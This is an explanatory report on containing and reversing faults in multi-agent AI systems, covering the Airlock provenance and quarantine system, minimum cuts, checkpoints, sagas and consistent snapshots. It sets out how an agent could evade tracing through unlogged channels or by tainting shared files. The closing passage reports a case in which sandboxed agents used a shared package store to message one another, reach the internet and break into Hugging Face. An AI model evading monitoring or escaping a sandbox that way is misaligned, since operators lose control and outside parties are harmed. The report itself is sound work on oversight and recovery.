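Programmers already have a tool for cutting off a failing part of a system, the *circuit breaker*, which Michael Nygard popularised in his book *Release It*. As *Circuit Breaker* (2014) explains, a breaker wraps one kind of call, such as a request to the bank's server, and counts how often it fails. It has three states:

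- *Closed*: calls go through. Each failure adds to the count, and a success resets it to zero.
- *Open*: once the count reaches a threshold, say five, the breaker returns an error immediately without making the call.
- *Half-open*: after a waiting period, the breaker lets a trial call through. If it succeeds, the breaker closes. If it fails, the wait starts again.

A circuit breaker works well when the bank's server is down and agents would otherwise pile up requests. In the invoice example, however, the research agent writes to the file, the payment agent reads it and the payment tool accepts the transfer. Every call succeeds, so the failure count stays at zero. A breaker connected to the detector could block further reads of the notes file from 10:06, but it has no record of which agents read the file earlier, and the payment agent already has the number in its context window. The half-open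 state is also a poor fit for agents that move money, because its trial requests would be real payments.

### Recording who read what

*AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that limits what each agent may do and records what it has read. A trusted program called the *site daemon* runs on every machine. Agents can reach one another and the outside world only through this program, and they never hold passwords themselves.

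Airlock, like the five-plane architecture, never gives a subagent more permissions than its parent has, and it also gives the subagent a time limit and a quota. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proves for a similar scheme that a subagent's worst-case damage always stays within its parent's. But such limits would not have stopped the invoice error, because it spread through a shared file.

The daemons therefore log every task, read, write and outside action. A central coordinator combines the logs into a provenance graph, in which arrows run from each piece of information to the work that used it. Arrows also connect consecutive turns of a conversation, because an agent may remember what it read earlier.

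When an alert flags a faulty output, the coordinator traces forward through the graph. A piece of work is *tainted* if it is the flagged output or used something already tainted. Timing matters because an agent that last read the notes file at 9:55 can't have picked up an entry written at 10:00. In the example, the trace leads from the entry to the payment agent, then to the queued transfer and the message the agent will send at 10:12.

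Airlock's default response, *full quarantine*, pauses all tainted work, withdraws that work's permission to act outside the system, and holds every tainted output and pending action. This requires no further calculation, but it also stops the payment agent from serving the manufacturer's other suppliers.

### The cheapest set of switches

Airlock's alternative response looks for a less disruptive combination of switches. The company first lists its *protected effects*, the outside actions that tainted work must never trigger. Airlock then treats the tainted work as one end of a network and the protected effects as the other. A *cut* is a set of switches that together block every route between the two ends, and a *minimum cut* is the least disruptive such set.

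At 10:06, the wrong number can still do harm by three routes: the queued transfer, another transfer that the payment agent might submit, and its message to the supplier's agent. Suppose the payment agent also has three correct invoices to pay, two other suppliers to notify and three questions from staff to answer. The manufacturer has these switches:

| Switch | Routes it closes | Healthy tasks it interrupts |
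|---|---|---|
| Hold the £18,000 transfer | Queued transfer | 0 |
| Freeze the whole payment queue | Queued transfer, new transfers | 13 |
| Withdraw the agent's permission to submit transfers | New transfers | 3 |
| Withdraw its permission to message suppliers | Message | 2 |
| Pause the payment agent | New transfers, message | 8 |

Holding the transfer and withdrawing both permissions closes all three routes and interrupts 0 + 3 + 2 = 5 healthy tasks. Full quarantine, which pauses the agent and holds the transfer, interrupts 8. Freezing the queue and withdrawing the permission to send messages interrupts 15. The first option is therefore the minimum cut, and it lets the agent keep answering staff.

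If the alert had come at 10:02, before the payment agent read the file, hiding the entry would have closed every route without interrupting anything.

A program can find a minimum cut by treating the routes as pipes and the cost of each switch as the capacity of a valve. The most water that can flow from one end to the other equals the cost of the minimum cut, here 0 + 3 + 2. Airlock solves ordinary cases this way in about 0.03 milliseconds. If one switch closes connections in different parts of the network, as revoking a shared password does, the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. Airlock then tries the combinations of up to 12 such switches or uses a general optimisation program.

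The result depends on how accurately the system estimates the work that would be lost, and Airlock's estimates were poor. Their rank correlation with the work actually lost was 0.13, partly because most runs lost no work. In a later check, basing the estimates on each agent's expected future work raised the correlation to 0.7.

### Switches that act in time

A switch prevents harm only if it takes effect before the action commits. Airlock therefore counts a switch only if

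*current time + planning allowance + expected delay < commit time*

Suppose the alert comes at 10:09:50, holding a single transfer takes 15 seconds, and freezing the queue takes two. The hold would take effect at 10:10:05, after the money has left. The least disruptive workable cut is now to freeze the queue and withdraw the permission to message suppliers, which interrupts 15 healthy tasks instead of 5.

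The freeze doesn't have to last, though. The manufacturer can lift it as soon as the hold on the £18,000 and the withdrawn permissions are in force, so the correct transfers leave a few seconds late. Airlock uses temporary holds in the same way:

1. It applies the cheapest cut and labels all the work that the fault could still reach, so that the daemons hold any new action from it. If the cut may come too late, Airlock also holds everything that leaves the tainted work.
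2. It waits until every affected machine has confirmed its switches and the coordinator has read that machine's log up to the confirmation. The logs may reveal more tainted work, so Airlock traces again.
3. Once the confirmed switches separate all the tainted work from the protected effects, Airlock calculates the cheapest cut again and lifts any hold it no longer needs. Withdrawn permissions stay withdrawn.

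If a confirmation or a log is missing, the verdict is "indeterminate", as in Zhu and Wang's shutdown protocol, and Airlock lifts nothing. Zhan and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, tainted work can't produce a protected effect once the third step's check succeeds. The proof doesn't cover effects between the alert and the successful check. That interval had a median of 0.18 seconds in the main tests, which is short compared with the payment tool's queue but long enough for a fast agent to act.

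When the researchers also delayed the control commands by one or four seconds, the median interval grew to 1.15 and 6.17 seconds respectively, but no harmful action got out after the alert. A version that ignored deadlines let one through in 1 of 12 runs at the four-second delay. A single run is little evidence of how much the deadline rule helps in practice. The expected delay can be wrong, though, since Airlock's was 400 milliseconds and the slowest 1 per cent of commands to the busiest machine took about 2.3 seconds or more.

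### A corrupted schedule in a smart home

The clearest comparison of the four responses used a smart-home service with three agents. A planner supplies a schedule for the devices. An assistant uses the schedule to answer questions and switch a desk lamp, and it remembers earlier turns of the conversation. A third agent operates two other devices every five seconds without reading the schedule. Scripted workers stood in for the agents so that each response was tested on the same events.

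Zhan and colleagues corrupted one entry in the schedule. The early alert came before the assistant had read it, and the late alert came 15 seconds after the assistant began work. Each cell below shows two averages over five runs, the first for the early alert and the second for the late one.

| Response | Harmful lamp commands | Answers affected by the bad schedule | Correct answers | Commands by the independent agent |
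|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 / 13 | 45 / 33 | 0 / 0 | 13 / 10 |
| Block the faulty schedule at its source | 0 / 13 | 0 / 33 | 45 / 0 | 13 / 10 |
| Cut the planner's future links | 17 / 11 | 45 / 33 | 0 / 0 | 13 / 10 |
| Stop the faulty agent's team | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 13 / 10 |
| Block every device command | 0 / 0 | 45 / 33 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 9 / 0 | 13 / 10 |
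| Airlock, minimum cut | 0 / 0 | 35.6 / 32.6 | 9 / 0 | 13 / 10 |

For the early alert, the simplest response, blocking the schedule at its source, worked best. It prevented all the harm and kept all 45 answers correct. Both versions of Airlock managed this in only one run out of five, which explains the average of 9. In the other four runs, the assistant read the schedule before the hold took effect. The minimum cut also wrongly counted affected answers as work worth keeping. In a simulation that gave those answers no value, the cut blocked the schedule in time in all 120 runs.

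After the late alert, blocking the source prevented none of the 13 harmful commands. Airlock and stopping the team each prevented all of them without disturbing the independent agent. No response produced a correct answer, because the bad schedule was already in the assistant's memory. The minimum cut let the assistant keep talking, but nearly everything it said was based on the bad schedule. That may be acceptable for casual conversation, but a company whose customers rely on the answers should include answers in the list of protected effects.

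The result was better in a second experiment with real language models, where agents prepared meeting rooms from a shared calendar and controlled physical lamps. The researchers corrupted one booking and ran the system 161 times with six sets of models. The agent that read the corrupted booking accepted it in every run that included it. Without containment, runs on one local model produced 60 wrong lamp commands and announcements after the alert, and runs on the other models produced 75. With either version of Airlock, there were none. When the planner had read the corrupted booking, full quarantine left all six of the users' questions unanswered, while the minimum cut let the assistant answer five of them correctly.

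### Larger workflows and existing controls

Zhan and colleagues also ran seven scripted workflows, each with seven agents on three sites. In the table below, "healthy work kept" is the share of the unaffected work at risk that finished without having to be repeated.

| Response | Runs without a harmful effect after the alert (of 54) | Healthy work kept (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Block the faulty output at its source | 3 | 100% |
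| Cut the flagged agent's future links | 12 | 100% |
| Stop the faulty agent's team | 15 | 99% |
| Stop every task downstream in the plan | 54 | 38% |
| Block all protected effects | 54 | 65% |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 54 | 83% |
| Airlock, holding only tainted outputs and actions | 54 | 94% |
| Airlock, minimum cut | 54 | 100% |

Tracing accounts for most of the benefit. The minimum cut and a cruder method that picks switches one at a time both kept a median of 100 per cent of the work. In 48 matched runs, the cut kept 4.3 percentage points more work than full quarantine, a difference that could be due to chance. Its large advantage over quarantine, 100 per cent against 54, comes from ten runs of one workflow in which tainted agents kept starting new tasks at the highest rate tested. Across 1,860 simulated pairs with spreading faults, the cut kept slightly less work than full quarantine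 but prevented harm slightly more often. A simpler rule, which holds tainted agents' protected actions and withdraws their permissions, came within 0.3 percentage points of the cut on both measures. The manufacturer could therefore start with good records and that rule.

The tests also included the controls that come with two common systems, the A2A protocol and LangGraph. These are the results for faults that consisted of wrong data:

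| Control | Runs without a harmful effect after the alert | Healthy work kept (median) |
|---|---|---|
| A2A: cancel the faulty agent's tasks | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| A2A: block its output | 0 of 42 | 100% |
| A2A: cancel everything | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| LangGraph: block the output and resume | 6 of 18 | 68 points less than Airlock's cut |
| LangGraph: cancel the run | 18 of 18 | 0% |
| LangGraph: return to a checkpoint | 18 of 18 | 16% |
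| Airlock, full quarantine | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| Airlock, minimum cut | 42 of 42 | 100% |

A2A cancels one task at a time, and success is not guaranteed, according to pub.dev's *cancelTask method*. LangGraph can return to a checkpoint from before the fault, but according to LangChain's *use time travel*, every later step then runs again, including requests to outside services. Repeating a request does harm if it makes a payment, though not if it only controls a lamp. In the tests, returning to a checkpoint repeated 111 tasks and 25 outside actions.

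Handing work from one agent to another took between 165 and 836 milliseconds with Airlock, compared with at most 50 milliseconds with A2A. Total workflow times were still within 8.5 per cent of those with A2A, because most of the time went on the work itself.

### An alert that names the wrong source

Nearly all of these comparisons used an alert that named the true source of the fault, which real detectors often can't do. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*, tested methods for finding the step that caused a failure, using 184 records of failed runs. The methods first filter each record down to its most unusual steps and their neighbours, then use a language model to choose among them. The best combination named the right agent in 72.3 per cent of cases but the right step in only 50 per cent.

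Starting the trace at the wrong step can leave part of the fault untouched. If the alert names the payment agent's transfer instead of the notes file, tracing forward finds the £18,000 but not the planner, which may have copied the same number into tomorrow's assignment. Airlock can trace backwards to list possible sources, but it can't always identify the true one. In all 36 runs with an alert about a symptom, it ranked the symptom first and the true source second. Acting on the first candidate was enough in 27 runs but failed in the nine where a planner's error had fed several branches. Starting from every candidate at once would be safer but would stop more healthy work, as a false alert does.

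Airlock's own detectors caught 35 of 36 faults in which agents exceeded their permissions or time limits. The detectors wouldn't flag the invoice error, because every agent stayed within its permissions.

### When the graph blames too much

Like Tether's labels, a log shows what an agent received, but not what it used. Airlock assumes that everything delivered to an agent influenced all its later output, unless the agent's software declares which inputs it used. Suppose twelve agents open the notes file at the start of every task. If the log records only that they read the file, one wrong account number taints all twelve, and full quarantine becomes a general halt. If the log records which entries each agent received, and only one agent received the wrong number, the other eleven can keep working.

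With every handover, the trace marks more agents that the error never reached. If three agents read each tainted output, the trace marks 3 agents at the first step, 9 at the second and 27 at the third. If only one reader in three uses the wrong information, the error reaches about one agent at each step.

Security researchers have long known this problem in ordinary computers as *dependence explosion*. *Threat Detection and Investigation with System-level Provenance Graphs* (2020) explains that a program with *m* inputs and *n* outputs has up to *m × n* possible flows of information. *HADES* (2024) singles out long-running programs, because each input is then treated as a cause of everything that follows. An assistant with a permanent memory is such a program. Giving the payment agent a fresh context window for every invoice would keep one supplier's wrong number from affecting the next supplier's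 payment.

No general method can remove all unnecessary dependencies from a record. *Provenance as Dependency Analysis* (2007) proves for database queries that no program can always decide whether a correct record of dependencies is as small as possible. Language models make the task harder because they paraphrase what they read, and a text can change an agent's decision without any of its words appearing in the result. For example, a web page could lead an agent to use a different tool. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) therefore recommends controlling what influences an action as well as what the action contains.

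In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) counted false alarms and missed influences across 400 scenarios, half of which contained a real influence from an untrusted source on a sensitive action. FIDES, a system that mainly checks whether a known route connects the source to the action, raised 106 false alarms and missed 92 real influences. NeuroTaint, which compares meanings instead of exact words and tests whether the agent would still have acted without the suspect source, raised 16 false alarms and missed 13. But NeuroTaint works on the records of finished runs, so it can't yet decide which transfer to hold while the agents are running. The researchers built both NeuroTaint and the benchmark.

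Airlock's broad assumption keeps it from missing an influence merely because an agent rephrased what it read. The disadvantage appeared when Airlock, in observation mode, monitored three coding agents revising a document. Three writes based on outdated text tainted 11 of the 22 entries on the agents' shared board. An agent that read a tainted entry to correct it became tainted too, so a strict quarantine could have stopped the repair. Like Tether, Airlock doesn't yet let a person declare corrected work clean.

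### When a record is late or missing

When a record arrives late, the coordinator traces through an outdated graph. Zhan and colleagues overloaded their coordinator with a workflow of 63 agents, and with 63 sites the logs typically arrived 52 to 91 seconds late. Airlock correctly reported "indeterminate" in all 22 runs and lifted no holds early. But tainted actions still got out in 21 of them, because Airlock couldn't hold work it hadn't yet identified as tainted. The manufacturer would need a cruder fallback, such as freezing the whole payment queue until the logs catch up. That would make 13 payments late, ten already in the queue and three still to be submitted.

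A record that was never made is more dangerous, because nothing shows that it is missing. Suppose an employee copies the wrong number from the notes file into a chat message, and a second payment agent reads it there. The graph has no arrow from the notes file to that agent, so Airlock could report the fault as contained while the second agent pays. A summary can also break the trail if the software that stores it doesn't record its sources. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) recommends testing whether such records survive summarising and retrieval.

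*Agent-Sentry* (2026) treats a value as hostile if its stated source doesn't appear in the record. This rule would be too strict for most text, but it suits bank details, since the manufacturer has no good reason to send money to an account whose number is of unknown origin.

### A controller that agents can't touch

Airlock also depends on its daemons, coordinator and message system. Zhan and colleagues allow for crashes and network failures, but assume that these parts never give false reports. If the payment agent could run commands as an administrator on its own machine, it might alter the daemon's log or use the passwords stored there. Anyone who controlled the coordinator could release every hold, or stop the whole company by declaring everything tainted.

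The guarantee doesn't cover agents that try to evade the tracing. Such an agent could look for a channel that the daemons don't log. It could also write a harmless line into every shared file, so that an alert would mark everyone else's work as tainted and quarantine would cut off too much of the system to be practical. A general halt doesn't depend on knowing who read what, so it is the safer response when somebody suspects evasion.

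## Undoing what agents have done

Quarantining the notes file stops the wrong account number from spreading but doesn't recover the £18,000. The manufacturer still has to repair what the agents did with the number, and some of their actions are much easier to undo than others.

| Kind of effect | Example | What the manufacturer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Restorable | The research agent writes the wrong number into the notes file | Put back the version saved before 10:00 |
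| Compensable | The payment agent transfers £18,000 to the wrong account | Ask for the money back |
| Irreversible | An agent e-mails a confidential price list to a competitor | Limit the consequences, for instance by changing the prices |

To restore something, a company needs control over it and a good copy made before the agent changed it. In IT Brew, a PwC executive recommends leaving critical changes to ordinary scripts, which can write an "undo file" containing the original state or the exact reverse operation. Restoring a notes file doesn't remove any summary that an agent has already made from it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, describes the same problem with deletion, which often removes an entry but not the copies derived from it.

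An effect can also become harder to undo over time. If the holder of the wrong account withdraws the £18,000 and disappears, the transfer becomes irreversible in practice.

### Delaying the commit

The manufacturer can avoid some of these repairs by making actions wait before they take effect. IT Brew describes a cleaning company whose agent files job records and could overwrite a good record with a bad one. A second agent now collects new records in a temporary store and notifies an employee, who can reverse a mistake. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* likewise recommends that a policy engine offer responses besides allowing and denying, including "defer", which makes an action wait until a condition is met.

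The right delay depends on how quickly errors are found, and a delay achieves nothing if nobody checks the queued payments. Suppose the manufacturer checks them continuously and finds half of the remaining errors every ten minutes. A six-minute delay then catches about 34 per cent of the errors, a 30-minute delay 87.5 per cent and a one-hour delay 98 per cent.

Steps that depend on a delayed action, such as the message to the supplier's agent, must wait too. Some actions, such as a booking that returns a reference number, can't wait because the agent needs their result to continue.

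### Saving and restoring an agent's state

For anything on its own machines, the manufacturer can use checkpoints. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, examined 12 systems that save and restore agents' work and found three main types:

- Some save the agent framework's own records, such as the conversation, the progress of the job and intermediate results.
- Coding agents usually save the project's files.
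- The most thorough systems save a whole *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment, including its files, memory and running programs.

Files and program memory should be restored together. If the manufacturer restores only the files, a running program may still hold the contents of a file that no longer exists. Restoring only the program may leave its memory out of date with files that have since changed.

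Saving all of a program's memory and files used to be slow. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) observed in *DeltaBox* that an agent's step changed only about 12 per cent of the program's memory and 0.005 per cent of the files on average, so their system saves only the changes. For files, it freezes the current layer and adds an empty one on top to collect later changes. It can then go back by switching to an earlier set of layers. For memory, it keeps a frozen copy of the program from which it can quickly start a new copy.

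DeltaBox took about 11 milliseconds to save a checkpoint on coding tasks in which agents try a step and go back if it fails, and it did this while the agent was waiting for the model. Restoring took 1.9 milliseconds on average, or 9.3 if the frozen copy was no longer in memory. E2B, an established sandbox system, took 1,072 milliseconds to save and 425 to restore on the same kind of work. At DeltaBox's speed, a company can save after every step and lose very little correct work when it goes back.

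None of this can reverse a bank payment. *Planarian* (2026) describes a similar system and explicitly limits what it can restore to the state inside the agent's container (a type of sandbox). A restored agent may also repeat its work and make the same payment again. Crab, another sandbox system, deals with this by giving the restored agent stored responses for actions it has already completed, according to *Resume Means Resume* (2026).

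### Sagas

Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed a method for long database jobs that would otherwise hold up shorter ones. They split a job into steps and give each step a compensating action. If *T₁* to *Tₙ* are the steps and *C₁* to *Cₙ* the compensations, the database guarantees one of two sequences:

*T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ*

*T₁, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₁*

In the first, every step succeeds. In the second, the job fails after step *j*, and the system compensates for the completed steps in reverse order. Others can see and use the result of each step as soon as it commits, even if the saga later fails.

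Suppose the manufacturer had organised its payment as a saga. At 10:20 the supplier reports that no money has arrived, so the last step fails:

| Step | Action | Compensation | Result after 10:20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reserve £18,000 in the budget | Release the reservation | Not attempted |
| 2 | Transfer the money | Ask for it back | Fails, because the account holder has withdrawn it |
| 3 | Mark the invoice as paid | Reopen the invoice | Succeeds |
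| 4 | Tell the supplier's agent that the money is on its way | Send a correction | The message arrives, but the goods have left |
| 5 | Confirm that the supplier has the money | None needed | This failure starts the compensation |

The system undoes the steps in reverse order from step 4. The correction message counts as a success because it was delivered, although it doesn't bring back the goods. Reopening the invoice works. Then the bank reports that it can't recover the money, and the saga is stuck without reaching either of its two guaranteed endings.

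It would be wrong to carry on with step 1, because releasing the reservation would make the budget show £18,000 that the company no longer has. But some compensations should still run after another has failed. If the correction to the supplier were still outstanding, for example, it should go out whether or not the bank can help. The designer therefore has to decide in advance which compensations depend on which others.

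The system can also retry a failed compensation if repeating it does no harm. A second request to return the same transfer is harmless if it carries the same reference number, but a second refund could pay a customer twice. If retries fail, the system should record that £18,000 is missing and pass the case to a person. The manufacturer still owes the supplier £18,000 and needs to make a new payment to the correct account.

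A better order of steps would have prevented part of the damage. If the payment agent had waited for step 5 before sending its message, the supplier would still have the goods. It makes sense to leave the actions that are hardest to compensate until as late as possible.

### Automatic compensation in tests

*SagaLLM* (2025) applied sagas to teams of language-model agents. A model plans the whole job in advance and writes the program that carries it out, including a compensation for each step. If the plan fails, the system runs the compensations and plans again.

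Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, leave the planning to the agent and add a separate recovery program. It works as follows:

1. The program records every tool call and its result in a permanent log.
2. If a call fails, it tries again, unless the error looks permanent.
3. If that doesn't help, a language model looks for an alternative tool.
4. If no alternative works, the program goes through the log backwards and compensates for each completed call.
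5. It tells the agent what happened, and the agent decides what to do next.

To undo a flight booking, for example, the program has to pair "book flight" with "cancel flight" and use the confirmation number from the booking to cancel it. Developers can specify such pairs in the agent's configuration or the tool's description. Otherwise, a language model guesses them.

On five standard planning tasks, RAC succeeded in all 15 runs, but so did an ordinary agent without any recovery program. Perera and colleagues therefore added three tasks with failures that the instructions didn't mention. These are the successful runs out of three with the model Gemini 2.5 Flash:

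| Task | Ordinary agent | Agent with instructions for recovery | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines fail briefly, and trying again is enough | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Machines fail permanently, and the agent must give up cleanly | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| The third of three flight bookings fails, and the agent must cancel the other two | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The flight task is the best test of undoing, since the other two tasks need little or no compensation. RAC did best, but it apparently ran about 15 compensations per attempt when two would have been enough, and it used twice as many tokens as SagaLLM. With the more capable GPT-5.4, every system failed all three attempts at this task.

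Three runs per task are too few for firm conclusions. For one of the standard tasks, the paper also lists three successes out of three for RAC in one table and one out of three in another. SagaLLM may have been at a disadvantage because its published code didn't run and Perera and colleagues had to repair it. In one extra test without limits on tokens or rounds of planning, the repaired version got stuck in a replanning loop and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations, each of which could be a cancelled order in a real company.

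RAC's design also has gaps that matter to the manufacturer. If it can't find a compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects, which is sensible for a tool that prints text but wrong for one that sends e-mails. It undoes everything in the log, so if a run contained ten correct payments and one wrong one, it would try to reverse all eleven. According to the published algorithm, it stops and reports an error at the first compensation that fails, so the run's earlier steps are not undone.

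Research on rollback is scarce. Ding and colleagues classified 435 works on agents with lasting memory and related subjects. Only 27 (6 per cent) offered any rollback mechanism, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. Some of the 27 describe systems that restore only an agent's memory, so even fewer can reverse effects on the outside world. The survey covers research literature, so the share among commercial products could differ.

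### How restoring one agent can undo another's work

Going back is harder when agents have exchanged messages. Suppose the manufacturer's three agents start work at 9:00 on the morning of the invoice error and save their own checkpoints at different times:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:20 | The planner saves a checkpoint. |
| 9:25 | The planner sends the research agent a list of suppliers. |
| 9:30 | The research agent saves a checkpoint. |
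| 9:40 | The payment agent saves a checkpoint. |
| 9:42 | The payment agent sends the planner a list of overdue invoices. |
| 9:45 | The research agent sends the payment agent the day's exchange rates. |
| 9:50 | The payment agent starts matching 40 invoices with their orders, all correctly. |
| 10:00 | The research agent writes the wrong account number into the notes file. |

At 10:20 an operator restores the research agent to 9:30, which removes its mistake. But the restored agent has no record of sending the exchange rates, and it may find different ones when it repeats the work. The payment agent would then be relying on a message that, in the restored history, was never sent. To remove this contradiction, the operator restores the payment agent to 9:40 and loses the 40 correctly matched invoices.

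At 9:40 the payment agent hadn't yet sent the list of overdue invoices, so the planner, which has received that list, must return to 9:20. At 9:20 the planner hadn't yet sent the list of suppliers, but the research agent's 9:30 checkpoint already contains it, so the research agent must go back to 9:00 and start again.

This is the *domino effect*, which Randell introduced in a 1975 paper on fault-tolerant software, as Randell (2025) recalls in *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations*. In the worst case, every agent returns to the beginning. Saving more often doesn't necessarily help, because a message may still fall between any two checkpoints. The 1975 paper also proposed "conversations", in which a group of processes coordinate their checkpoints. The processes save their states as they enter a conversation, communicate only with one another during it, and leave together once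 all their results have passed a test.

### A restore point for all the agents

A set of checkpoints is *consistent* if it contains no effect without its cause. In particular, if one agent's checkpoint includes receiving a message, the sender's checkpoint must include sending it. Wu and colleagues state the general condition in terms of events. If *H* is the set of all events that the checkpoints reflect, and *a ≺ b* means that event *a* contributed to event *b*, then

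*if b ∈ H and a ≺ b, then a ∈ H*

for all events within the saved parts of the system. The individual checkpoints in the timeline fail this test, because the research agent's includes receiving the list of suppliers and the planner's doesn't include sending it.

Chandy and Lamport published a method for taking consistent snapshots in 1985. It doesn't require the agents to stop:

1. One agent saves its state and sends a special marker to every agent it can send messages to.
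2. An agent that receives a marker for the first time saves its own state and sends markers in the same way.
3. An agent that has saved its state also saves any message that arrives from a given sender before that sender's marker. These messages were in transit when the snapshot was taken.

The method works if messages between any two agents arrive reliably and in order. Any message that an agent sends after saving its state then arrives after the marker, so the recipient saves its own state before reading the message. As a result, no checkpoint can show a message as received but not yet sent.

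The manufacturer must treat the notes file as another agent in the snapshot, because information passes through it without any message. The bank won't take part, so even a perfect snapshot won't cover the £18,000. The manufacturer has only three agents, all on its own machines, so it could also pause them all, wait for messages to arrive and save everything at once.

The manufacturer may not need to restore any agent to an earlier point, though. A provenance graph would show that the payment agent matched the 40 invoices before the wrong number existed, so the manufacturer could keep that work, correct the notes file and restart the research agent with a clean context window. This preserves far more work than a full restoration, but a missing entry in the graph could leave part of the error in place.

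### When a correct restoration is unsafe

Suppose the finance manager approves a payment at 11:00 and the system saves a checkpoint at 11:05. At 13:00 the manager withdraws the approval because the goods are faulty. The payment agent crashes at 14:00, and the system restores it exactly as it was at 11:05. The restored state still includes the approval, so the agent could make a payment that the manager has forbidden.

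In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu and colleagues divide such problems into five types. They ran 347 tasks on each of five systems, restored one randomly chosen checkpoint per run and recorded what went wrong:

| Problem after restoration | Example | Share of the 1,735 runs |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint omits something the agent needs | The agent's record says it has checked a file, but the file itself comes from an older template | 67.2% |
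| The restored parts come from different moments | The record says "tests passed", but the program is the version from before the repair | 28.2% |
| The outside world has changed | A list of recipients still includes an employee who has since left | 11.4% |
| A repeated step turns out differently | A random selection of tests misses a defect that the first selection found | 67.7% |
| The agent has lost the record of an effect that still exists | The agent requests a second access key, and the first stays active without anyone tracking it | 2.3% |

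Wu and colleagues counted a problem if it affected anything that could change the task's outcome, so these figures don't measure how often restoration causes harm. The last type was rare mainly because few tasks had lasting effects on outside services, so it would probably be more common in a company that makes payments.

How well a restore works depends greatly on what the system saves. E2B saves files and memory together, and in its 347 runs it never omitted anything relevant or combined parts from different moments. LangGraph saves only its own records. It omitted something relevant in 300 runs but never combined parts from different moments. Cline, a coding agent, combined parts from different moments in 249 runs, partly because it lets users restore files and the task history separately. Even with E2B, restored agents met a changed outside world in 55 runs and took a different path in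 175.

Changing when the system saves its progress doesn't prevent outside actions from being repeated or skipped after a crash. If the system pays a supplier first and records the payment afterwards, a crash in between can lead to a second payment. If it records the payment first, a crash can leave the supplier unpaid. Wu and colleagues built 96 small workflows involving payments, messages and other lasting changes, and interrupted each one between the action and its record. Recovery repeated or skipped the action in 90 cases when the action came first and 93 when the record came first. The test shows that both orders can fail, but because the interruptions were deliberate, it doesn't measure how often crashes cause these errors in practice.

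The remedy is to check what the restored agent relies on before it acts again. For the manufacturer, this means:

1. Keep a permanent record of outside effects that the restoration can't erase, and give each payment a fixed reference number so that the bank or a gate can reject a repetition.
2. Ask the bank what has happened since the checkpoint.
3. Check approvals, permissions and test results against their current status. An approval should apply to one amount and one account, and expire once the agent has used it.
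4. Save exact values. Wu and colleagues found 1,357 vague references to outside circumstances in the agents' records, including 222 uses of "now", which means something different after a restoration.

*ACRFence* (2026) describes a system that automates part of this. The system logs every irreversible tool call, and when a restored agent makes a call, a language model compares it with the log. If the call has the same purpose as an earlier one, the agent receives the old result and the action is not repeated. If an important detail has changed, such as the recipient, the system blocks the call until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the work.

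This would suit the invoice example. A restored payment agent that tried to pay the supplier's correct account would have to wait, giving the manufacturer time to find out what had happened to the first £18,000. But the language model could be wrong about whether two calls are equivalent, so an exact reference number is safer for payments.

### Undoing transactions between companies

The manufacturer can't restore anything that belongs to its bank or its supplier. Chan and colleagues propose infrastructure for voiding or reversing agents' actions on other parties' systems, much as banks cancel fraudulent payments. They suggest that two users could agree in advance to reverse a deal between their agents if an independent party, possibly an automatic monitoring system, finds that one agent manipulated the other. Such a rule might cover a forged web page only if it also applied to errors that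 neither trading partner caused.

Somebody still has to bear the loss. If the holder of the wrong account has spent the £18,000 and the bank refunds the manufacturer anyway, the bank loses the money. If the manufacturer cancels the purchase after the supplier has sent the goods, the supplier may have to pay for transport in both directions. The account holder may also have paid the money to a third company that did nothing wrong, and reversing that payment too would extend the chain of failures from agents to businesses. The parties therefore need to agree in advance how far back a reversal may go and who pays for it.

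Companies may resist having to reverse transactions. Handling the requests would take staff or computing time, and Chan and colleagues point out that online shops would find it harder to predict demand if customers' agents could cancel orders at unpredictable rates. They suggest that governments could intervene where the benefits outweigh such drawbacks, as the United States did by giving consumers the right to dispute fraudulent credit card payments.

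An easy undo can make people careless, which economists call *moral hazard*. Suppose a check on account numbers costs £5 per payment and reduces the chance of an £18,000 error from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. The check is worth having because it prevents an average loss of £9 per payment. But if the bank refunds every error in full, the manufacturer saves £5 by dropping the check, and the bank's expected loss rises by £9.

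Chan and colleagues suggest addressing this through insurance, in which those who want access to reversals would pay premiums, deductibles and co-payments. In this example, the check would save the manufacturer money only if the manufacturer had to bear more than £10,000 of each loss. A small deductible would therefore change little, whereas a rule refusing refunds to companies without the check could work immediately.

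Chan and colleagues leave open how people might abuse reversals. A buyer's agent could, for example, order the same part from ten suppliers, keep the first delivery and report the other nine orders as errors. A trader could let an agent buy at today's price and claim a malfunction only if the price falls. A short deadline for claims would limit both tactics, but it would also block claims from honest companies that discover an error late.

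## The assumptions behind containment, tested on the 2026 incidents

An operator who relies on gates, halts and quarantines makes five assumptions:

1. The operator knows every channel through which the agents can reach one another or the outside world.
2. The switches lie beyond the agents' reach.
3. Somebody understands an alert and acts on it in time.
4. Stopped work does not start again.
5. Nothing that matters has already left the system.

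If all five assumptions are true, operators can stop the agents they run, and stopping them ends the harm. If one is false, a stop may still work, for instance because no agent uses an overlooked channel, but operators can't rely on it. An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 tested all five.

### What operators saw and stopped

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether models can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. According to OpenAI's August technical report, each agent had its own isolated environment without direct internet access, but the agents fetched software packages from a shared internal store. They used the store to exchange messages and later to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

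| Date | What operators saw | What they stopped | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
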